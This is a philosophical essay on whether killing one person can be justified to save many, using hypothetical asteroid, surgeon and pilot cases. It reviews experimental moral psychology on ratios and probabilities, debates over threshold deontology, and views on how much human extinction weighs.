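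Although the number of lives at stake made no clear difference within either story, answers differed between the two. About half the participants would kill one person to save two from terrorists, compared with four-fifths in the missile story. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute this to the amount of detail, since other researchers have found that people are more willing to act in concrete cases. But the man's plan against the terrorists requires the bystander's death, whereas the people in the field die as a side effect of the explosion. Under the doctrine of double effect, this makes Bob's act easier to justify, which could explain some or all of the gap.

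Bob's position also resembles that of President Irving, who bombs Worcester to save New York. Thomson expected most people to reject what Irving does, even at about one death for every 45 lives saved, but most of these participants approved of Bob at one death for every two. Perhaps people object less to firing a rocket at a missile than to dropping a bomb on a city, or perhaps Thomson misjudged what most people think.

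The ratio result may not extend to the asteroid. Someone who judged by ratio alone would treat killing 1.6 billion people to save 8 billion in the same way as killing the passenger to save the five crew members. But philosophers who believe in thresholds usually have catastrophes in mind, where what matters is the total loss. The largest total in the studies that fixed the ratio at 1 to 2 was 200 people, so they cannot show whether the size of a disaster starts to affect people's judgements at some higher level.

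### A risk of killing and a chance of saving

In these stories the outcome of each choice is certain. Ryazanov and colleagues extended the ratio to uncertain cases by multiplying each number of people by a probability:

expected ratio = (number who might be saved × probability of saving them) ÷ (number who might be killed × probability of killing them)

Suppose the pilot's push would certainly save five people in the module, but has a 25 per cent chance of killing all four people in a capsule. The expected ratio of lives saved to lives killed is (5 × 1) ÷ (4 × 0.25), which is 5, the same as for certainly killing one to save five. Now suppose the push will certainly kill one person, and the asteroid has only a 1 per cent chance of hitting a station with 500 people aboard. The expected ratio is (500 × 0.01) ÷ (1 × 1), which is also 5. A consequentialist who goes by expected numbers of lives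 would treat all three cases alike.

In one experiment, 616 participants judged versions of the missile story in which Bob's rocket would certainly save the people in the house but might not kill the people in the field. In another, 603 participants judged versions in which the rocket would certainly kill the people in the field, but the missile might not have hit the people it threatened. The experiments used expected ratios of 1.25, 2 and 5. The table shows the share of participants who favoured firing at an expected ratio of 5.

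| Probability | Risk on the killing side | Chance on the saving side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 92% (might kill 100, saves 5) | 44% (kills 1, might save 500) |
| 10% | 81% | 67% |
| 20% | 91% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 78% |
| 100% | 86% (kills 1, saves 5) | 93% (kills 1, saves 5) |

The probability of killing people made no reliable difference. People were about as willing to run a 1 per cent risk of killing 100 people as to kill one person for certain. But approval fell as the benefit became less certain, even though the expected number of lives saved stayed the same. The drop was about as large when the expected numbers killed and saved were nearly equal. If firing would kill four people and certainly save five, 72 per cent favoured it, but only 27 per cent did when killing four would avert a 1 per cent chance of 500 deaths.

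A similar pattern appears in choices about money, where people usually prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff. But people also tend to prefer a gamble to a sure loss, and participants showed no such preference about killing when they judged one plan at a time. Ryazanov and colleagues offer a moral explanation. The duty not to kill is strict and also forbids imposing a serious risk of death. The duty to help is looser and leaves some choice about whom to help and how, so people may reasonably favour a rescue that is sure to do some good.

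A simpler explanation, that people judge the act by its most likely result, may be enough. When the missile has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the house, Bob will most likely have killed somebody for nothing, whereas when the rocket has a 1 per cent chance of killing, most likely nobody dies.

In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (2021), Ryazanov and colleagues found that people also judged equal increases in the probability of harm differently depending on the final level. In an example from Nelkin and colleagues, participants were confident that the agent should raise four bystanders' risk of death from zero to 25 per cent to save two people, but not that he should raise it from 75 to 100 per cent, although each increase adds one expected death.

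Participants showed no clear preference between raising the risk of death from zero to 95 per cent and raising it from 95 to 100. For four bystanders, the bigger increase adds 3.8 expected deaths and the smaller one 0.2, so participants were willing to accept far more expected deaths to avoid making any death certain. Neither consequentialism nor any existing version of threshold deontology explains this.

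People also answer differently when they see two plans side by side. Participants who judged only one plan were about equally confident in a plan that would certainly kill one person and in one that carried a 25 per cent risk of killing four. Participants who had to choose between the plans preferred the one that spread the risk. Nelkin and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person can think that one plan is better than doing nothing and that another is better still. Other differences of this kind are harder to reconcile. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies that people may reverse their ranking of two sacrifices when the question changes, which is one reason to doubt the method in general.

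These findings apply more directly to real asteroids than the findings about certain outcomes do. While 2024 YR4 had about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, a government that could have prevented the impact only by doing something certain to kill someone would have been in the situation that participants liked least. Participants would probably have minded much less if deflecting the asteroid had only exposed people elsewhere to a small new risk. But the largest group in these experiments had 500 people, and participants may not feel the same reluctance when an asteroid has a 3 per cent chance of hitting a city.

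### A threshold or a gradual weighing?

Ryazanov and colleagues argue that threshold deontology is the only main theory that fits all their results. Their first study supports part of this. Participants were randomly assigned to different versions, and 27 per cent accepted killing 99 to save 100, while 80 per cent accepted killing one to save 100. Unless the groups happened to differ, at least half the participants would have refused the first plan and accepted the second. A strict consequentialist accepts both plans and an absolutist refuses both, so neither theory describes those people. The groups had only 26 to 30 members each, so the true share of such people could be a good deal lower or higher.

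A consequentialist can reply that people do not always believe what a story says. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants, which found that people replace the stated outcome with their own estimate of what would happen, and that these estimates affect their moral judgements. Anyone who gives the plan less than a 99 per cent chance of working should refuse to kill 99 people to save 100 on consequentialist grounds alone.

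This reply is much weaker for killing one to save two, since a consequentialist would refuse only if the plan were more likely to fail than to work. Yet about half the participants refused to kill one to save two, while only a fifth refused to kill one to save 100. Doubts about the story cannot easily explain such a large difference.

A subtler consequentialist might count a killing as much worse than an ordinary death, and so require many lives saved for each person killed. Nelkin and colleagues answer that in the terrorist story the people at risk would be victims of killing too. One killing is still better than two, so this consequentialist should accept even killing one person to save two. This answer works well there but less well for an asteroid or a missile launched by accident. The consequentialist could also say that agents should give special weight to killings they commit themselves,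 but that view is very close to threshold deontology.

We can't tell from the ratio studies whether each person has a threshold, because every participant judged only one ratio. The average rating rises smoothly with the ratio, either because each person weighs the killing against the lives saved and gradually becomes more comfortable with it, or because each person has a sharp limit, say 1 to 2 for one participant and 1 to 50 for another, so that more people say yes as the ratio grows. The conflict that Rosas and colleagues measured fits gradual weighing quite well, since people would feel most torn when the two sides were nearly equal. But people unsure of their own limit might feel equally torn near it.

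A dilemma about war provides better evidence of weighing. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked what would be morally right when killing civilians would save soldiers. Besides the all-or-nothing options, participants could choose a compromise in which some civilians died and some soldiers lived, and many did.

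A fixed limit on the ratio wouldn't obviously lead people to compromise. Suppose every civilian killed would spare the same number of soldiers. If that number is above a person's limit, the person should want as many civilian deaths as possible, and otherwise none. Someone who chooses a number in between seems to be giving weight to both sides. Guzmán and colleagues also found that people's answers across different versions passed a strict test of consistency from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which roughly means that a single ranking of the possible outcomes could account for all of a person's choices. They think that neither deliberate reasoning nor a struggle between emotion and reason can explain these results, and that people instead have a mental system for trading off moral values.

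Offering a range of options may itself draw people towards the middle, so the share who compromise could depend partly on the format. The organ version allows no compromise, because the surgeon either kills the passenger or does not. People who give gradually more weight to the lives at stake as the number rises must still answer yes or no, so their answers will look like those of people with a threshold.

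The evidence counts against a single threshold that applies to every case. In the missile story, 64 per cent of participants favoured killing four people to save five, a lower ratio of lives saved to lives lost than the one that divided participants evenly in the terrorist story. Ryazanov and colleagues accept that people's limits vary and that how the victim dies affects the judgement. If these limits count as thresholds, most people's are far below the catastrophes that philosophers usually have in mind, at least when the deaths are a side effect.

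### How close the experiments come to the asteroid

There is plenty of evidence about threats to the crew or the module. The space station has 1,000 people aboard, a little beyond the 500 lives in Trémolière and Bonnefon's experiments. The ratio studies go up to 200 people whom the agent can certainly save. Rosas and colleagues used 100,000 lives, which is closer to the population of a city. Nichols and Mallon's virus is the only one of these cases that approaches the stakes for Earth.

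In Bartels's footbridge case, billions of people die if nobody pushes the man, but Bartels does not say that everyone dies or that civilisation ends. The participants' answers therefore don't show how much weight they would give to the loss of all later generations. About a quarter of participants still called the push wrong, but some of them might accept a different killing, so the share who think no number of lives could ever justify one may be smaller.

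The results also come from different kinds of killing. The evidence for large numbers is mostly about pushing someone or killing by other physical force, whereas the clearest evidence about ratios comes from a scenario in which an explosion threatens people in a field. This hardly matters for the pilot, since most people accept diversion even when it saves only five, but it matters a good deal for the surgeon. When Bartels raised the number in danger from six to 20, approval of the transplant rose by 0.05 on his scale, compared with 0.17 for the footbridge. Given what people say about the virus, it is reasonable to guess that most would let the surgeon operate to save the Earth, but the number of lives at which they would change their minds is probably higher for the surgeon than for someone on a bridge.

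## Can a ban on killing give way when enough lives are at stake?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone can consistently forbid the surgeon to kill to save five lives but allow it to save the Earth. Absolutists and consequentialists each give the surgeon a single answer, however many lives are at stake, so only threshold deontologists have to justify changing theirs as the number rises. The organ version suits this dispute better than the diversion version, because the surgeon needs the passenger's body and so can't appeal to the distinctions that may excuse the pilot.

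### Refusing whatever the number

One of the best-known defences of absolutism is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's pamphlet *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956). She wrote it to explain why she opposed Oxford University's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as American president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, and that the bombings were a clear example.

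Her critics called this high-minded. By her account, they asked which she would choose if she had to boil one baby or let a disaster strike a thousand people, "or a million people, if a thousand is not enough". She didn't answer, but she agreed that the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, since the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. But the invasion was the alternative only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender and disregarded Japan's wish to negotiate.

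That answer works for Truman but not for the surgeon. Negotiation can't stop an asteroid, and no foolish policy has forced the choice, so an absolutist has to face the question about the baby directly. Anscombe's principle forbids killing the baby, because "always" applies whether the killing would save a million people or 8 billion.

The principle is narrower than it may sound. Anscombe held that a bomber who attacks a dockyard as carefully as possible is not necessarily a murderer, even if some innocent people are certain to die. Someone who follows her could therefore allow the pilot to push the asteroid onto the capsule but forbid the surgeon to operate, even when the whole Earth is in danger.

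Part of her case concerned responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she complained that every well-known English moral philosopher since the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would allow the killing of innocent people to avert a catastrophe. She blamed the assumption that people are as responsible for what they merely foresee as for what they intend. On that assumption, a surgeon who refuses to operate is as responsible for the deaths on Earth as one who operates is for killing the passenger, so refusing looks indefensible. Without it, a surgeon who refuses has killed nobody, because the asteroid caused the deaths.

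Anscombe was also a Catholic who believed in a divine moral law. People who trust God's promise that avoiding injustice is in their own interest have a reason to obey that law and leave the outcome to God. Secular absolutists can't appeal to this reason. Immanuel Kant endorsed the Latin saying "do justice though the world perish", which closely fits the asteroid case, but in his German version only the world's rogues perish.

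Some philosophers have declined to give a verdict. Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider killing the innocent to avert disaster. Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thought that such horrors lie beyond morality and that people caught up in them simply act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology treats both replies as evasions, which seems fair, since the surgeon still has to decide whether to operate. Williams did give an answer in practice, though, since he expected people to do whatever averted the horror.

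### Killing even for five

Consequentialists think a surgeon should kill one person if the organs would save five others, so they use larger numbers mainly to challenge people who disagree. In a case called Revised Transplant, scientists can grow human organs in a laboratory, but only by a procedure that kills the original donor. One donor would provide enough organs to save a million people. Someone who allows no exceptions to the ban on killing has to let the million die. Someone who accepts the procedure but objects to killing one person to save five has to explain why the larger number makes killing that person permissible.

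Consequentialists still have to defend killing one person to save five. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell begins his defence by comparing two possible worlds, neither of which involves a killing. In one, five hospital patients die for lack of organs, and a passer-by goes on to live a happy life. In the other, the passer-by's head falls off by chance as he walks past the hospital, and a doctor uses his organs to save all five. If the worlds are otherwise the same, Chappell thinks we should prefer the one in which the five survive.

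Now God offers you two buttons, one for each world, and will wipe your memory afterwards. Chappell thinks you should press the button for the better world. He then fills in the details of the accident. A freak wind stretches an invisibly thin, razor-sharp wire across the path at neck height and later blows it away without hurting anyone else. This shouldn't change your choice. Finally, God gives you the wire instead of the buttons, and you can throw it away or fix it across the path yourself. Chappell sees no morally relevant difference between this choice and the last one, so he concludes that you should fix the wire, killing the passer-by to save five.

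Someone who believes in constraints can accept the first step, because preferring that an accident happen doesn't commit anyone to causing it. Pressing the button is the doubtful step. Chappell says that pressing it kills nobody and only makes real a world in which an accident occurs. But the passer-by dies because you pressed it, and his death is how the five survive. If pressing the button seems innocent, that may be because God acts between your pressing it and the accident. It's much harder to defend pressing the button and then refusing to fix the wire, so the argument is a problem for anyone who objects only to the last step.

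In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), Chappell imagines that five people are each about to commit a murder, and someone else can stop them only by killing a sixth person. Chappell takes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya the idea that if you shouldn't do some harm yourself, you shouldn't want other people to do it either. An onlooker who accepts that this killing would be wrong should then prefer the five murders to the one killing that would prevent them.

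The trouble comes from comparing these outcomes with a failed rescue, in which the sixth person dies and the five murders happen anyway. A failed rescue is far worse than a successful one, because five more people die. The onlooker thinks the five murders are better than even the successful rescue, so the onlooker must think they are better than the failed rescue by a wider margin, although the failed rescue adds only one death. The onlooker therefore seems to treat that one killing as worse than five murders.

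A defender of constraints can reject Setiya's idea and say that the constraint applies only to the agent, so others may hope that the agent breaks it. That hope is odd when five lives are at stake. It is much less odd when the asteroid is heading for Earth, and even people who could never kill the passenger themselves might hope that the surgeon will.

### Holding until a catastrophe

Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, based *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on rights that nobody may violate for the general good. He left open whether those rights hold even in what he called a moral catastrophe. In a later remark, quoted in Anthony Ellis's *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992), Nozick said he had not imagined a smooth transition between rights holding and giving way. He compared the change to the sudden jumps studied in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics.

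The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that deliberately killing an innocent person is impermissible unless nothing else can prevent some very large evil, such as fifty innocent deaths. Cook, in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* (2017), doubts that this clearly makes Nagel a threshold deontologist. But Nagel also said that absolutist restrictions should hold unless the utilitarian reasons against them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain".

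The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who calls himself a threshold deontologist, developed the view in an essay on torture. As Larry Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore thinks that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that someone may do so to save a large enough number. He sets the threshold so high that few, if any, decisions faced by real interrogators would reach it. Moore compares the constraint to a dam, behind which water can rise a long way without any effect until it spills over the top.

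In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer applied a related idea to the bombing of German cities. He argued that a state may deliberately attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both close and exceptionally horrifying, as a Nazi victory would have been. Britain could claim this when it stood almost alone against Germany, but not in the later years of the war, when most of the victims died. Walzer also condemned the bombing of Hiroshima and, like Anscombe, thought the Americans should have tried to negotiate.

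Walzer's test therefore concerns the survival of whole political communities, and a large net saving of lives, which Anscombe conceded to Truman's defenders, would not be enough to pass it. An asteroid that threatened everyone on Earth would easily meet the test, but one heading for a city of a million might not if the rest of the country would survive. Someone who sets the threshold at fifty lives, as in Nagel's example, would let the surgeon operate at much lower stakes, to save the station.

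Christa Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, describes a case close to the organ version. Nuclear bombs are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. An agent named Janik can deactivate them only with a detonator that somebody has placed inside an innocent bystander, and removing it will kill the bystander. Johnson thinks it is implausible to forbid this, but that a surgeon still must not kill a sixth person to save five patients.

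### Two ways to state the threshold

Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, legal scholars who want to add moral constraints to the economic analysis of law, express thresholds as formulas. Let B be the number of people saved and C the number killed. One formula uses the difference between them:

B − C > K

The other uses the ratio:

B / C > M

The threshold deontologist has to choose values for K and M. Suppose both are 1,000. Killing 10 people to save 2,000 leaves 1,990 more people alive than doing nothing, so it passes the difference test. But it saves only 200 people for each person killed, so it fails the ratio test.

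| Killed | Saved | Difference test (K = 1,000) | Ratio test (M = 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 4: fails | 5: fails |
| 1 | 1,005 | 1,004: passes | 1,005: passes |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,990: passes | 200: fails |
| 10 million | 8 billion | 7.99 billion: passes | 800: fails |

When only one person dies, as in the organ version, the two tests almost always agree. With these settings, the surgeon may not operate to save the crew alone, but saving the station and crew together is just enough to permit it. The choice of test matters when the agent has to kill many people.

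The difference test has the odd result that the same killings, saving the same people, can be permitted when one agent does them all but forbidden when several agents divide them. Suppose that ten surgeons on ten spacecraft could each kill one passenger to save 900 people. Each killing would leave 899 more people alive, which is below the threshold, so every surgeon must refuse. But if one agent could kill all ten passengers and save all 9,000 people in a single act, the difference would be 8,990, and the agent could go ahead. The ratio test avoids this because the ratio is 900 however the agents divide the killings.

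The ratio test gives its strangest results when the numbers are very large. Suppose that the only way to save Earth was to kill everyone in a space colony of 10 million. The ratio would be 800, which is below M, so the test would forbid the killing and 8 billion people would die. The difference test allows this sacrifice, but it would also allow killing 7.9 billion people to save 8 billion. Participants in the terrorist and missile experiments judged mostly by the ratio, though the totals were far smaller. A threshold deontologist could combine the tests or let M fall as the total rises, but would then have more numbers to justify.

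The threshold may also depend on what the agent does to the victim. The Stanford entry distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every constraint, from a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs more to justify it. The philosopher Samantha Brennan defends a sliding scale, arguing that much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than killing them.

### Why draw the line there?

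The most common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Why should the surgeon be free to kill for 1,000 people and not for 999? Ellis gives the problem a precise form. Terrorists threaten to kill hostages unless you murder somebody. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves everyone on a hijacked plane. Ellis supposes that a threshold deontologist calls Act 1 wrong and Act 400 right. It then seems that the deontologist must accept four claims:

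- At some number, the act changes from wrong to right.
- Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
- That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
- The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These claims can't all be true. Ellis considers several ways out and rejects them. One is that a wise person can judge where the line falls, but judgement has to rest on some considerations, and nobody can say what they are. Another is that the line exists although we don't know where it is. Ellis compares this with the belief that a fetus becomes a person at a moment we can't identify. He thinks that belief is false but intelligible, because there could be a fact about personhood that we have missed. But it's hard to imagine what more anyone could learn about 27 deaths that would make them a sufficient reason when 26 were not.

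The most popular reply appeals to vagueness. A killing needn't become right at one particular number of lives saved, just as a man doesn't become bald by losing one particular hair. Ellis accepts that wrongness could fade gradually, and that there could be cases between a murder that saves 56 people and one that saves 57, such as one that saves 56 and the manuscript of a good novel. But he thinks a blurred boundary between 50 and 60 needs a justification as much as a sharp one at 57. Wide agreement roughly determines where red turns into orange, but it can't settle a moral boundary, because people must be able to criticise the morality of their own group.

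A deeper worry is that the wrong of murder and the number of lives saved have no common measure. A driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital can weigh one risk to life against another, since the limit exists to reduce such risks. But on a deontological view, the wrong of murder does not come from its consequences at all. Ellis doubts that anyone can weigh such a wrong against a number of deaths.

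Threshold deontologists can use an argument from Anscombe, even though she was an absolutist about killing the innocent. When critics told her that nobody could draw an exact line between legitimate and illegitimate targets in war, she called this an absurd argument against drawing any line, since some cases are clearly on one side or the other. Similarly, the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that we can rank Mozart above a talentless painter without a scale that measures both music and painting. If so, people can judge that saving 8 billion lives outweighs the wrong of one killing, even if they don't know whether saving 800 would.

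Brennan proposes a more structured threshold, on which the total at stake must be large enough but only some losses count towards it. Each person who benefits must have a certain minimum at stake, so preventing headaches, however many, could not justify a murder. At least one of them must also have as much at stake as the victim. In his master's thesis, Cook objected that this last condition forbids cutting off one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs, yet lets the thumbs count if one more person's arm is in danger too.

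None of this applies to the asteroid case, because everyone in the asteroid's path stands to lose as much as the passenger. That leaves only Brennan's total, and asking how large it is raises Ellis's question again.

In the thesis, Cook proposes replacing the line with a range. Between, say, Act 50 and Act 100, killing and refusing are both permissible, and above that range killing is a duty. He would set the range by finding where people become unsure and where they become sure again, then taking the average for each culture. He thinks this is not arbitrary, because threshold deontology exists to give structure to common-sense morality. Alexander has said that even if almost everyone settled on 56, he would want a deeper explanation before trusting that number.

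The experiments also raise a problem for Cook's method. People's limits varied from story to story, so the average would depend heavily on which stories the researchers chose.

Zamir and Medina reply that weighing unlike things is a problem for almost any moral theory that recognises more than one value. This is a good reply to consequentialists who count one killing as bad as a hundred deaths, since nobody can say why the number should be a hundred. It doesn't work against a utilitarian who counts only well-being.

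Ellis suggests modelling morality on law, because legislators can pick an arbitrary point within a sensible range, guided by the law's purpose. He doesn't conclude that people should become absolutists or consequentialists.

The arbitrariness objection succeeds against anyone who claims to know exactly how many lives would justify the killing. It is a much weaker reason to think the surgeon should give the same answer for the crew as for the Earth. Only the surgeon who could save the station is left without guidance, because 1,005 lives might or might not be enough.

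### Does the reason against killing run out?

The passenger has the same claim to life whether five or a million others need the organs. If the objection to killing for the crew is that nobody may treat the passenger as a supply of spare parts, it seems to apply equally when the city is in danger. Alexander complains that threshold deontologists deny that people are resources for others, then treat them as resources once the number is high enough. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes the charge in similar terms, as the claim that thresholds are foreign additions with no connection to the theory they are supposed to rescue.

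Kamm's account of constraints suggests one reply to the objection that the passenger changes from a person into a resource at the threshold. She connects the constraint against killing with inviolability, a status that every person has and that she allows can come in degrees. If nobody may kill a person to save five or fifty others, that person has a high status, even if someone may kill them to save a million. On this view, the passenger had strong but limited protection all along, and so did everyone on Earth.

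Johnson argues that the threshold comes from the same respect for persons that explains the constraint on killing. Respecting people's dignity means not treating them in certain ways, but it also means taking account of everyone affected by what we do or fail to do. A surgeon who ignored 8 billion people would fail to respect them. This explains why numbers should matter to a deontologist, but not how large the threshold should be. The five crew members also have dignity, so a defender must still explain why respect for them isn't enough to justify killing one person.

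Another critic, Saul Smilansky, thinks in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003) that anyone who reasons like this is no longer a deontologist. He imagines that terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. Punishing that person may be the right decision, but in his view nobody can make it *as* a deontologist, because punishing the innocent is a model case of injustice. He would call people who accept the punishment pluralists, meaning that they recognise two independent kinds of moral reason.

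Cook replies that the two kinds of reason are far from equal in threshold deontology. If the threshold is fifty lives or more, the constraint determines the verdict in nearly every case people actually meet, as it would under absolutism. He admits that Smilansky's label might be appropriate if the threshold were much lower. The label seems to matter little, since a pluralist and a threshold deontologist could give the surgeon the same advice however many lives are at stake.

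A similar worry is that threshold deontology is really a form of consequentialism. According to the Stanford entry, it may be possible to show that the sliding-scale version gives the same verdict in every case as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does. But two theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons, and those reasons affect what the surgeon should feel and do after killing the passenger.

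### Puzzles just below the threshold

Even a threshold that everyone accepted could produce strange results. Alexander uses examples about torture and assumes that the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

In one example, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in separate places, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother on live television until he reveals where one hostage is. Now only 99 people are in danger, so it seems that the police have to stop, having tortured a woman to save one person. Cook argued in his thesis that they shouldn't stop, because they were justified in starting in order to save all 100, and this justification covers the whole process. If they had known that the terrorist would reveal only fifty locations, they shouldn't have started. This seems correct, and the problem doesn't arise in the surgeon's case anyway,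 since nobody can stop halfway through killing the passenger.

Alexander also imagines that there are only 99 hostages, one too few to permit torturing the mother. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, so that 100 lives are at stake, then torture the mother and save everyone. The man is better off than before, because the explosion might otherwise have injured him.

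There is an equivalent in space. Suppose that the surgeon may kill once 1,000 lives are in danger, but the station has only 994 people aboard, and the crew brings the number in danger to 999. Someone then tricks the pilot of a passing supply ship into docking there, which raises the number to 1,000. The surgeon may now kill the passenger, and the supply pilot gets home safely with everyone else.

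Cook replied that tricking the man is itself wrong, because it uses him as a means to torture someone else. Saving 100 lives justifies one torture and nothing more, so the police can't justify the trick as well. With a million hostages, they could justify both. This reply rules out the trick, but the same result can happen without one. If the supply pilot happens to dock at the station, the arrival of one stranger makes it permissible to kill the passenger. Any sharp threshold has this consequence. The consequence is less disturbing if the surgeon's reasons to kill strengthen gradually, so that the pilot's arrival makes only a slight difference.

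In the third example, the 100 hostages are in danger again, and the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. They may torture one person, but not two, to save 100. Alexander asks which of the two they have wronged.

Cook answered that the moral harm of breaking a constraint is impersonal, so it belongs to neither sibling in particular. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that constraints protect people. A simpler answer seems to be that the police carried out a plan to torture two people, and 100 lives were not enough to justify that plan, so both victims can complain.

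### Must the surgeon kill, and does the passenger still have a complaint?

Alexander summarises Moore as holding that killing becomes "permissible or mandatory" beyond the threshold, which leaves open whether a surgeon who could save the Earth may refuse to kill. At the lower end of Cook's range the surgeon may kill but need not, and above the range the surgeon must.

A deontologist could also separate whether the surgeon may kill from whether the surgeon must. Most deontologists think that people are normally free not to do the most good they can, for example by spending money on their own projects. The Stanford entry notes that this freedom may have a threshold too, beyond which a person must act to prevent a disaster. A surgeon who may kill to save the station might therefore be free to refuse, because killing someone is a terrible thing to have to do. But when 8 billion people will die,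 even before counting the end of civilisation as a further loss, anyone who thinks the surgeon may kill will find it much harder to deny that the surgeon must.

Even if the surgeon is right to kill the passenger, the passenger may still have been owed better treatment. Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which means acting against it, from violating a right, which means infringing it without justification. Johnson uses this distinction to say that the constraint still applies beyond the threshold, so the surgeon who saves the Earth infringes it but does not violate it.

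To show that this is more than a matter of words, Johnson compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to an efficient charity. Janik kills a bystander to stop a bomb that would kill 10,001 people. We would admire Claudia for acting gladly and without hesitation. If Janik acted that way, we would worry about his character. We would expect him to be reluctant, to mourn, and to find some way to honour the person he killed.

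Johnson borrows the term "tragic-remorse" from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze for what Janik should feel. Ordinary remorse would imply that he should have done something else. Simple regret would be too weak because Janik chose to kill. So would the special regret that Williams attributed to a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. De Wijze thinks people in Janik's position do wrong in order to do right, whereas Johnson thinks Janik does nothing wrong but has compromised someone's dignity and may owe reparations for it.

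Cook goes further than Johnson and says that punishing an innocent person to save a city can be the right thing to do, all things considered, while still wronging that person. It would then be appropriate for the agent to feel some regret and make amends. Both Cook and Johnson can say that the surgeon owes something to the passenger's family. This gives them an answer to Alexander, because the surgeon would owe nothing if the passenger were only a resource to be used up.

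A consequentialist can explain at least some of this. People who could kill without reluctance would be dangerous to live with, so it's good that most of us would feel terrible even when killing was the right choice. But that explanation relies on the benefits of having such feelings, so it would hold even if the passenger had no complaint. Johnson's explanation is that the passenger does have one. Someone who thinks the surgeon would owe the passenger's family an apology, even if it did no good, has a reason to prefer Johnson's explanation.

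## How much does the survival of civilisation weigh, and is a small chance of saving it enough?

The thresholds described so far count only people who are alive when the asteroid arrives. If it destroys the Earth, it also prevents every later generation from existing, and philosophers disagree about how much moral weight that adds to the 8 billion deaths. The answer hardly matters if the surgeon is sure of saving everyone, since 8 billion lives would pass almost any threshold, but it matters much more if the chance of saving them is tiny.

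### Is extinction worse than 8 billion deaths?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the larger one would kill 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and the smaller war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the wars was very much greater.

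His reason was how long civilisation could last. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history took one day, he wrote, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of all future happiness. Other people think the mere sum of happiness has little value, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret the loss of the greatest achievements, which were still to come.

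The utilitarians in this argument hold the total view, which measures an outcome by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, while the average view uses the average. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average well-being of 20 on some scale, and that a million billion more will live if the asteroid misses. If the future people also average 20, their existence makes the total about 10,000 times larger and leaves the average unchanged. If they average 50, the average for all of history rises to almost 50. If they average 10, it falls to about 10, so their existence makes the outcome worse on the average view, even though their lives are worth living. Living standards have risen over the centuries, so survival may well be better on the average view too, but the number of future people matters much less on that view than how well they live.

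Parfit rejected the simple total view because it implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion very happy people. He also considered the view that extra happiness stops adding value once there is enough of it in a given period. Extinction would still be a huge loss on this view, because the limit applies to each period separately and extinction would empty every future century. He gave up this view too, for other reasons, but it is one way to think extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths without accepting the total view.

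The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains why extinction is bad in terms of what people alive now would lose. Nigel Warburton, in *Everyday philosophy*, describes the thought experiment in Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), in which you learn that an asteroid will wipe out humanity thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks this would change how you see your life now, although you would never experience the disaster. In another version, borrowed from a P. D. James novel, everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, yet according to Warburton, Scheffler thinks many activities we value would lose their point. For example, someone whose research would take fifty years to help anyone would have an obvious reason to stop.

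Scheffler's account supports Parfit's ranking up to a point. After a war that kills 99 per cent of people, the survivors can carry on some of what the dead cared about, whereas after extinction nobody can. But on Scheffler's account the loss falls on people who exist, so it doesn't grow with the number of people who might have been born.

### Would the future be worth having?

On the total view, extinction is terrible only if future lives would be good on balance. Roger Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, doubts that we know they would be. He imagines an asteroid that would end all life on Earth and asks whether someone who could deflect it should. He thinks the answer is uncertain, even though nobody has to die to deflect it, which makes his case much easier than the surgeon's.

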